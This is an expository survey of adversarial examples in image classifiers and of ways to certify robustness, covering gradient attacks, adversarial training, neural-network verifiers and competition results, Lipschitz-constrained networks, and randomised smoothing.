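# Whether adversarial robustness can be guaranteed for complex vision tasks

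## Adversarial examples and what a guarantee would say

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple functions (layers) with millions of adjustable numbers (weights). A training procedure tunes the weights on labelled examples until errors become rare. The last layer gives each label a score, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score. Researchers compare classifiers on a few shared image collections. MNIST contains small grey scans of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and ImageNet contains ordinary photographs in a thousand classes, usually fed to networks at 224 by 224 pixels. ImageNet is the closest of the three to what cameras record in use, and much of the difficulty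 lies in moving up to it from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep networks in 2013. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They raised or lowered the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by about one grey level, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, a strong ImageNet network of the time, labelled the altered one a gibbon.

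Such a change would almost never arise by chance. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) notes that random noise has to be very strong to fool a typical network, while a tiny change in the right direction is enough for almost any image. So a classifier can do well on ordinary and noisy test images and still fail on a slightly altered version of every image in the test set.

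### Robust error and norm balls

To ask for a proof, one first has to write down which altered images count. Call this the perturbation set U(x): all the versions of an input x on which the classifier must still be right. The robust error of a classifier h is then the probability, over a random image x with true label y, that h mislabels at least one member of U(x):

robust error of h = Pr [ there is some z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ y ]

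Robust accuracy is one minus this. The definition assumes that y remains the right label everywhere in U(x), which limits how large the set can be. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that anyone who may change every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey, so no classifier can be robust to changes that large.

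In most of the literature U(x) is a norm ball, the set of all images within a distance ε of x. Two distances dominate. Under the ℓ∞ norm the distance between two images is the largest change to any single value, so the ℓ∞ ball lets every value move by up to ε at once. Under the ℓ2 norm it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the ℓ2 ball sets a budget for the total, which an attacker may spread thinly or spend in one place. (Whether either distance captures what people care about is in dispute.)

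The two are easy to confuse because papers quote both as small numbers. An ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, which papers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 radius of 1, spread evenly, changes each value by 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026, which is 0.66 of a grey level on a 0–255 scale. The same radius also allows a single value to change from 0 to 1 if all the others stay fixed. The table converts some common radii.

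| Perturbation set | Values per image | Grey levels per value, if spread evenly | Greatest ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ℓ2 radius 1 | 150,528 | 0.66 | 1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 radius 3 | 150,528 | 1.97 | 3 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 150,528 | 4 | 6.09 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 3,072 | 2.30 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 3,072 | 8 | 1.74 |

A proof for one ball therefore guarantees little about the other. An ℓ2 proof needs a radius of 6.09 to cover the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ ball. An ℓ∞ proof at 4/255 covers an ℓ2 ball of radius only 4/255, or about 0.016.

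### Attacks, and training against them

Gradient attacks use the same calculus that trains a network. Training computes how the loss (a number measuring how wrong the output is) depends on each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss depends on each pixel value, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step, moving every value by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, and after each one moves the image back to the nearest point of the ball if it has left. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much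 better, but acknowledged that there might be isolated points with a far higher loss that PGD doesn't find.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem: choose the weights that minimise the average, over images, of the largest loss anywhere in U(x). In practice, training runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights on the attacked versions. The formula has the form of a guarantee, since no allowed change can fool the network if the largest loss in U(x) is small enough. But PGD may not find the worst point, so the loss that training reduces may be well below the loss in the formula. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly. The same network's accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Adversarial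 training also lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet models with normally trained networks of the same architecture and found the robust models 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images, on average.

Measured robust accuracy depends so much on the attack that the field needed a common test. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced one called AutoAttack, which requires no tuning by the evaluator. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a method called FAB that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the test on 49 published models without random components and found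 lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases, and one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero.

AutoAttack is still the standard tool (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026), and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank models. A normally trained network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack at radius 8/255, while the top entry scores 73.71% under the same conditions. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four strong models on ImageNet, the best of which scored 79.7% on clean images and 62.3% under AutoAttack at radius 4/255. All of these scores under attack are upper bounds, because a stronger attack could lower them. The runner-up on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard would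 have ranked first with its 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a further attack lowered its score to 73.10%.

A two-point correction is small for this field. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on spoiling the gradient, for example by passing the image through a step with no useful derivative or by adding randomness. Most of the adversarial examples were still there, but the usual attacks could not find them. Attacks that used a smooth approximation of the problematic step, or averaged over the randomness, broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh in part. The paper also pointed out that an attacker needs only one success, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. No list of failed attacks can show that, however long it is, which is why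 people began to want proofs. When a proof and an attack exist for the same network, its true robust accuracy lies between the two results, and the gap can be small. For one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's test, the lower bound proved by its developers was 93.32%, and the accuracy measured under attack was 93.96%.

### The linear case, and why it does not extend

For a linear classifier the proof takes a few lines. Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier computes the score w·x + b and goes by its sign. Adding a change δ to the image adds w·δ to the score. If no value may move by more than ε, the most damaging δ moves each value by exactly ε against the sign of its weight, which shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is the ℓ1 norm of w, written ‖w‖₁. The label survives every change in the ball as long as ε‖w‖₁ is smaller than |w·x + b|, so the distance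 from x to the nearest change of label is

ℓ∞ margin = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁

For the ℓ2 ball the same argument gives |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. The margin is exact: below it no adversarial example exists, and just above it one does. (The formula ignores the rule that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Where that rule bites, the true margin is larger.)

The formula also explains why random noise affects the score much less than a worst-case change of the same size. If n values all have weights of roughly size m, the worst change shifts the score by εmn, whereas changes with random signs mostly cancel and shift it by about εm√n. An ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so the ratio between the two shifts is √150,528, or about 388. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the effect in a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they moved each value by 0.25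 in the worst direction.

They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear functions. The margin formula would nearly solve the problem if networks were linear everywhere, but many are linear only within regions. These networks consist of linear steps and ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Within a region where the same units stay on, the network is linear and the formula applies with that region's w and b. But a small change to the image switches some units on and others off, and each pattern has its own w and b. A network with k units has up to 2^k patterns. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation and found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions. It also found that the network is markedly less linear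 in the gradient-sign direction than in a random one, so the local formula breaks down in the direction an attacker would take.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that, for the networks in practical use, current mathematics offers no closed-form description of the regions that carry each label. The margin is still well defined. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, defines it as the smallest ε at which the classifier stops being robust at x, but there is no fast way to compute it. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the margin. A proof of robustness requires a lower bound, found either by working through the patterns of units switched on and off or by bounding them all at once.

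### Certificates, learning theorems and impossibility theorems

Researchers use the phrase "theoretical guarantee" for three sorts of result that answer different questions.

A certificate is a proof, for one network f and one input x, that f(z) = f(x) for every z in U(x), sometimes with a small stated probability of error. The proof does not involve the true label, so a wrong answer can have a valid certificate. Certified accuracy therefore counts only certified images that the network also classifies correctly. A certificate for one photograph does not cover the next, so estimating robust error on new images requires statistics. If 10,000 test images are independent draws from the same source as future images, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true certified accuracy within 1.4 percentage points of the measured one, with 95% confidence. If future images come from a different source, this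 bound may not hold, though each certificate remains valid.

A learning theorem concerns a training procedure rather than a particular network. Typically, it guarantees that for every distribution of a specified kind, given at least a specified number of examples, the procedure will with high probability return a classifier whose robust error is close to the best achievable within some class. The min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues does not provide this guarantee, because even a perfect solution on the training images would need a further theorem to show that its robustness extends to new images.

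An impossibility theorem, by contrast, proves either that every classifier has at least a certain robust error for a stated distribution and perturbation set, or that finding a good classifier for them takes an impractical number of examples or amount of computation. Such a theorem does not rule out certificates. If every classifier must have a robust error of at least 30%, correct answers can still be certified on up to 70% of images. Such a theorem applies to photographs only if they meet its assumptions.

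Researchers disagree about which kind of result to pursue. Some expect existing certificates to scale, mainly through better algorithms, better training and more computing power. Others think nobody has yet stated the property worth proving, and that certifying a larger norm ball would not solve this. A third group thinks theory should offer a different kind of guarantee, such as one for a classifier that may decline to answer. Much depends on whether any classifier for natural images can be both accurate and robust. People seem to be both, but some theorems suggest limits. Even if such a classifier exists, a training procedure may not be able to find it with a realistic amount of data and computation.

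## Proving that a given network is robust

People who expect certificates to scale admit that most proofs so far concern small networks or tiny changes, but they point to the speed of progress. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues tested a verifier on 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only 300 ReLU units, but checking a single property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers each settled all 186 standard properties of these networks, under a limit of 116 seconds per property. The same competition included an ImageNet network with 138 million weights. People who hold this view think that only engineering work remains before there are useful guarantees for photographs.

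Two approaches produce certificates that hold with certainty. Bound propagation computes bounds on an existing network's outputs over the whole ball. Lipschitz methods restrict the network's design so that its output cannot change quickly anywhere.

### Intervals, lines and splits

A network with one input x and two ReLU units is enough to show how bound propagation works. Let

h₁ = ReLU(x + 0.5) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5),

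and suppose the score of the correct label exceeds that of its only rival by

m = 1.1 − h₁ + h₂.

The original input is 0, and an attacker may change it to any value between −1 and 1. The label stays the same as long as m is positive. As x goes from −0.5 to 0.5, h₁ − h₂ rises from 0 to 1, and it is flat on either side, so m never drops below 0.1. With only one input, we can check this by plotting m. An image has thousands of inputs, so a verifier has to use bounds instead.

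Interval bound propagation computes a range of possible values at each step from the ranges at the step before. If x lies in [−1, 1], then x + 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 1.5] and x − 0.5 lies in [−1.5, 0.5]. So h₁ lies in [0, 1.5], h₂ lies in [0, 0.5], and m is at least 1.1 − 1.5 + 0 = −0.4. The proof fails even though the property is true, because this bound combines the largest h₁, which needs x = 1, with the smallest h₂, which needs x ≤ 0.5, and no input gives both. The intervals do not account for the two units sharing an input, and in a deep network this kind of error grows from layer to layer.

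Linear relaxation keeps x in the formulas. Take a ReLU unit whose input z can be negative or positive. Its output lies below the straight line joining its values at the two ends of the range, and above the line αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example this gives h₁ ≤ 0.75(x + 1) and h₂ ≥ α(x − 0.5), so

m ≥ 1.1 − 0.75(x + 1) + α(x − 0.5).

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side can fall to −0.4, which is no better than intervals. With α = 0.75, the x terms cancel and the bound is −0.025. Every slope in the allowed range gives a valid bound, so a program can use gradient ascent to search for a slope that gives a tight one without risking a false proof.

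The bound of −0.025 is close to zero but still negative, so it doesn't certify the label. Splitting the problem by whether h₂ is off or on does. If h₂ is off, then x ≤ 0.5, so h₁ is at most 1 and m is at least 0.1. If h₂ is on, then x ≥ 0.5, both units are linear, and m = 1.1 − (x + 0.5) + (x − 0.5) = 0.1. Since m is positive in both cases, the label is certified.

The verifier α,β-CROWN, whose team Huan Zhang leads at the University of Illinois, applies the same ideas to networks with millions of weights. It works backwards from the margin, replacing each undecided ReLU with a line, until it has a linear function of the pixels that lies below the margin. The lowest value of that function over an ℓ∞ ball is as easy to compute as for a linear classifier. The α in the name stands for the slopes of the lines, which the program tunes. When there are many inputs, splitting on whether a unit is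 on cuts the ball into pieces that are not boxes, so the program adds the split's condition to the bound with a weight β, which it also tunes.

The outer loop is called branch and bound. The program splits on a unit, bounds both halves, discards any half it has proved safe, and keeps splitting the rest until it has proved every branch safe, found a counterexample or run out of time. It also uses cutting planes, which are extra inequalities linking several units at once, and on smaller networks it can pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver. Most of the computation is large matrix operations, which suit graphics processors.

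### How hard the problem is

For a ReLU network, splitting eventually ends, but the number of branches can double with every undecided unit. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no verifier can be both exact and fast on every ReLU network.

One of the 2026 benchmarks, which converts logical formulas into networks, illustrates the reason. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. A clause such as "a or b or not c" can become the unit ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this unit outputs 0 when the clause is true and 1 when it is false, so the clause units add up to 0 exactly when the whole formula is true. Further units check that each input x is 0 or 1 by computing x − ReLU(2x − 1), which equals the smaller of x and 1 − x and is therefore zero only when x is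 0 or 1. These values are added into a second total. Deciding whether any input makes both totals zero is then equivalent to deciding whether the formula can be satisfied, which is the textbook NP-complete problem.

Four verifiers nevertheless settled all 100 formulas in the benchmark, some with as many as 100 variables. The theorem concerns the worst case, so believers in scaling are right that it does not rule out quick proofs for the networks people actually train.

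Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that many verifiers that don't split the problem into cases approximate the same convex problem, which relaxes each unit separately. They then solved that problem exactly, using more than 22 years of processor time. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this barely narrowed the gap between the robustness that could be proved and the upper bound set by attacks. Verifiers have improved since then largely by splitting and by adding constraints that link units together.

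Choosing the network to suit the bounds also has a limit. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proved that for some simple datasets, robust classifiers exist but interval analysis cannot prove any of them robust.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. The organisers run all entries on rented machines of equal cost, with the same networks, properties and time limits. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 checks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that tries PGD and then linear bounds with no splitting, settled 1,551 on a machine without a graphics processor.

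Many of these checks have nothing to do with images. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on the main image-classification benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Networks | Checks | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | one, 138 million weights | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | one residual network, 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | two residual networks, 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
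| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | two, 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Certified training, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | six convolutional networks | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| CORA: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 | nine fully connected networks | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Traffic signs | three networks with two-valued weights | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

None of these proportions is a certified accuracy. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the transformers, for example, the designers left out images that basic linear bounds can already certify, to keep the test difficult. The last two rows illustrate that a verifier cannot make a network robust. No entry proved any traffic-sign property, and α,β-CROWN found an adversarial example for most of these properties.

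The VGG16 row shows that the software can handle a full-size ImageNet network, but its 18 properties provide very little evidence about how often VGG16 is robust over a full norm ball. They range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 values, and Ladner and colleagues do not give the radii. A proof about a single pixel lets only three numbers vary, however large the network is. α,β-CROWN took between 9 and 26 seconds on each of 15 properties and about 1,050 to 1,100 seconds on each of the other three. Only one other verifier proved any of those three.

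Vision transformers cut an image into patches and let each patch draw on the others through a step called attention, which multiplies and exponentiates quantities that all depend on the input. Attention is much harder to bound than a ReLU, so the benchmark uses networks shrunk to two or three layers with three attention heads. It also replaces one normalisation step with another that is easier to verify. These networks label about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. At ℓ∞ radius 1/255, a single grey level, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties within 100 seconds each. The base version of the original vision transformer has 86 million weights, more than a thousand times as many as the benchmark networks.

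Another entry, ACT, returned proofs for all 200 transformer properties, many in about a second. The proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

A shortage of programmers is unlikely to be what holds verification back, since a team of two came close to matching a verifier that rests on years of research. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, using mostly the model Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck was the runner-up in both tracks, and in the main one it settled 3,108 checks and received no penalties. It combines most of the known techniques, including intervals, optimised slopes and a branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics processors.

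### Training networks to be provable

Ordinary networks have too many adversarial examples for proofs to succeed, and even an adversarially trained network can have bounds too loose for a proof. Certified training deals with this by computing intervals for each training image and adding a penalty to the loss for the worst output they allow. Training on that bound alone greatly reduces accuracy, so the current method, MTL-IBP, combines it with the loss on adversarial examples found by an ordinary attack.

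Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six networks this way for the 2026 competition. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
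| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, using about 35 days of computing without producing an answer. Kaulen concludes that verification is becoming a major bottleneck. The table's results at radius 2/255 support this conclusion. The wide network's certified accuracy is nearly six percentage points lower than the standard network's, but more than twice as many of its images are undecided. Its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%, while the standard network's is at most 72.6%, so the results don't show which is more robust.

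At a radius of 8/255, a perfect verifier would raise the standard network's verified accuracy by at most 1.34 points, to 36.8%, and only if every image that timed out were correct and robust. The best network on the public CIFAR-10 leaderboard keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius, though nobody has proved that figure. Most of the 38-point difference between it and the standard network's current verified accuracy must come from how the networks were trained, unless AutoAttack is missing a great many adversarial examples. The standard network's clean accuracy is also far below that of a normally trained network. Faster verifiers cannot recover either loss, so the scaling view depends on a better training method or a verifier strong enough to handle networks that weren't trained to be verified.

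### Proofs about the wrong network

The reliability of a certificate depends on the program that issued it. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results from eight of the 13 entries in 2026, counting missing counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts. The number per entry ranged from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, which had a bug that spoiled the counterexamples it returned. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, had 94. The true answer to a check is usually unknown, so the rules count a claimed proof as correct unless another entry finds a valid counterexample, and a false proof can go undetected. One benchmark tests for false proofs by hiding counterexamples where PGD is unlikely to find them.

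Many verifiers treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but it runs on 32-bit numbers and rounds after every operation. Near a boundary between labels, rounding can change the answer. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. They now require the altered input to obey its limits exactly, and they run it through one fixed version of the software. If the output meets the conditions only to within 0.0001, the entry keeps its points, but the counterexample no longer overturns another entry's proof. The organisers acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but doesn't resolve them.

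The network that a verifier analyses may also differ from the one in use. A developer usually trains a model in one framework and exports it to a standard file, which the verifier reads. If the framework and the verifier pad the edges of an image differently, the function can change without causing an error. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a system meant to close this gap using Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every proof. TorchLean defines a network once and uses that definition to run it, train it and prove things about it. Outside verifiers may propose bounds, but TorchLean checks each bound against the definition before accepting it.

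So far this works at a very small scale. On 30 properties of fully connected MNIST networks, TorchLean's own interval bounds proved none and its linear bounds proved 6, while a verifier running outside Lean found bounds good enough to prove 13. The team also certified a linear classifier for 8-by-8-pixel digits on 318 of 360 test images, at ℓ∞ radius 0.02. Exact treatment of 32-bit arithmetic is slow. One step in the design of a small neural controller took about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean and 0.015 seconds in ordinary software. The proofs still do not cover code for graphics processors. George and colleagues say they are not competing with the fastest verifiers. Their work shows what a complete chain of proof would involve, which α,β-CROWN's results on networks with millions of weights do not yet have.

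### Networks that cannot change quickly

Lipschitz certificates avoid the search altogether. A function f has Lipschitz constant K if |f(x) − f(z)| ≤ K‖x − z‖ for all x and z. Suppose f(x) is positive and its sign gives the label. To change the label, an attacker has to bring the value down to zero, a drop of f(x), and moving the image by a distance r lowers it by at most Kr. The label is therefore safe within the radius

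r = |f(x)| / K.

For a linear classifier, K is ‖w‖₂, and the radius equals the exact ℓ2 margin from the previous section. With more than two classes, the radius depends on the gap between the top score and the runner-up. If the scores taken together have Lipschitz constant K in the ℓ2 norm, the difference between any two of them has constant at most √2·K, so the radius is the gap divided by √2·K. Once K is known, certifying an input takes a single run of the network.

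It is hard to find a K that is not far too large. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' own constants, but this product can be much larger than the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million, and the certified radius is about a million times smaller than the true constant would give.

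Orthogonal layers keep a network's Lipschitz constant from growing with depth. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, and a product of such matrices also has a constant of 1. The nonlinear steps must not increase distances either. Taking absolute values meets this condition and, unlike a ReLU, does not set negative values to zero. Orthogonal layers are harder to train because an ordinary gradient step leaves the matrix no longer orthogonal. Earlier methods rebuilt the matrix at every step with computationally intensive operations such as inversion, and the networks stayed small.

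Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, keep each matrix orthogonal with less computation by multiplying it by a small rotation at each update. Computing a rotation exactly requires a matrix exponential, an infinite series, but large networks train in such small steps that the first few terms are usually enough. Once per pass through the data, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error. They also drop convolutions, the sliding filters that most image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. They prove that a filter on a single channel, with the image wrapped round at its edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices for mixing. Without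 the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%.

These changes allowed the team to train certified networks with up to two billion weights. The table compares them on ImageNet with two earlier designs, LiResNet and BRONet. Each LipNeXt row combines results from two separately trained models, one for each radius.

| Model | Weights | Clean, for radius 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, for radius 1 | Certified at 1 |
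|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is about 0.14, or less than a tenth of a grey level per pixel value if spread evenly. Covering the usual ℓ∞ ball would take a radius about 43 times larger. At 36/255, the two-billion-weight model's certified accuracy is half a point higher than that of the best BRONet. It has 23 times as many weights, though BRONet also trained on extra images from a generative model. The improvement at radius 1 is larger, but there the model misclassifies 59% of clean images and certifies the correct label for fewer than a quarter of all images.

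### How far the scaling tables reach

Hu and colleagues conclude that Lipschitz certification "can track modern scaling trends". Their main evidence comes from smaller experiments on 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, all at radius 1.

| Width, at 32 layers | Clean | Certified | Layers, at width 2,048 | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% | 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% | 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
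| 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% | 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% | 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Each step down the table roughly doubles the number of weights. Widening the network adds 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy per doubling, with no sign of slowing. Adding layers stops helping after 64. In a third experiment, with the total fixed at a billion weights, 32 layers did best, at 30.0%. A network with 128 layers and width 2,048 reached 28.9% in that experiment, but the same configuration has 26.8% in the last row above. The paper does not explain the difference, which is as large as the gain from a doubling, so small differences in these tables may not be reliable.

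The width column is evidence that larger models help over a sixteenfold range in size, but the gains are small. On all 1,000 classes, going from one billion to two billion weights added 1.3 points of certified accuracy at radius 1 and 0.9 at radius 36/255. Even at 1.8 points per doubling, raising certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.4% to 50% would take about 15 more doublings, or more than 30,000 times as many weights. The gain per doubling may not stay constant over that range, and the experiments do not cover ℓ∞ balls or larger radii.

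A shortage of data may limit progress before a shortage of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, increasing LipNeXt's weights from 64 million to 256 million raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. The LipNeXt paper attributes this to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated training images, a model with 512 million weights reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 55.8% certified accuracy at the same radius. More data therefore helps, but LipNeXt has not yet used extra data on ImageNet. Its training runs were also small by commercial standards. The one-billion-weight model was trained on a single machine with eight graphics processors, and the larger model on two machines. Supporters of scaling can fairly argue that it has not yet been seriously tried.

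The method also has a limitation that scale may not remove. The output of a network with Lipschitz constant 1 everywhere must change slowly even in directions that no attacker would use and on inputs that look nothing like photographs. Randomised smoothing, which the next section covers, doesn't restrict the underlying network in this way, but its guarantee has a small probability of error and requires thousands of runs per image.

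### Shorter proofs from understanding

All of these methods treat a network as a large formula. A different proposal is to find out how the network works first, then build the proof around that explanation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) on a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind language models, trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. The longest proof of its accuracy runs it on every possible input. A shorter proof can use the mechanism. If the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output, the proof only has to bound how often something interferes. They wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

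The obstacle resembles the problem with intervals. An explanation of a network leaves out small terms that look like noise. A proof has to assume the worst case for each of them, and these worst cases add up even when they could never occur together. This happened with a one-layer network and a task that can be described in one sentence. The property to be proved was also average accuracy over a finite list of inputs, which is easier to prove than robustness over a continuous ball. No one has an explanation of an ImageNet classifier that is complete enough to base such a proof on.

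Work on provable circuit discovery in 2026 uses verifiers to check explanations of how networks behave. A circuit is a small part of a network that is supposed to account for some behaviour. Researchers normally check this on a sample of inputs, whereas the new work proves that the circuit agrees with the full network over a whole region of inputs. This makes the explanation more trustworthy, but it does not yet make robustness proofs shorter, and it only works for networks that the verifiers can handle.

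## Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, whereas verifiers have to work through its layers and Lipschitz methods have to redesign them. The smoothing proof uses only the labels that the network returns for noisy copies of an image, so it applies to networks of any size or design. This is why the first certified ImageNet classifier, built by Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues, used smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the largest radius that can be certified from those labels alone. At the time, no exact verifier had handled a network with more than about 100,000 units.

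Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier g from any network f, and the certificate applies to g rather than f. For an image x, g returns the label that f most often gives to copies of x with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. The network f is as easy to fool as before, but to fool g an attacker has to change which label f gives most often to the noisy copies.

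### The theorem and its proof

Suppose f gives noisy copies of x the label A with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then returns A for every image whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

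To see why, let S be the set of inputs that f labels A. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, with at least a share p of its mass in S. An attacker who adds δ to the image moves the cloud by δ. We want to show that more than half of the moved cloud still lies in S. Since we know nothing else about S, the proof has to cover the worst case, which is the set that holds a share p of the original cloud and as little as possible of the moved one.

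The ratio between the two clouds' densities at a point depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ. The further back it lies, the more the ratio favours the first cloud. The worst S therefore consists of the points that lie furthest back, which makes it a half-space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. (This step is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of statistical tests.) For the half-space to hold a share p of the first cloud, its boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. Moving the centre towards the boundary by ‖δ‖ leaves a share of

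Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

inside, which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

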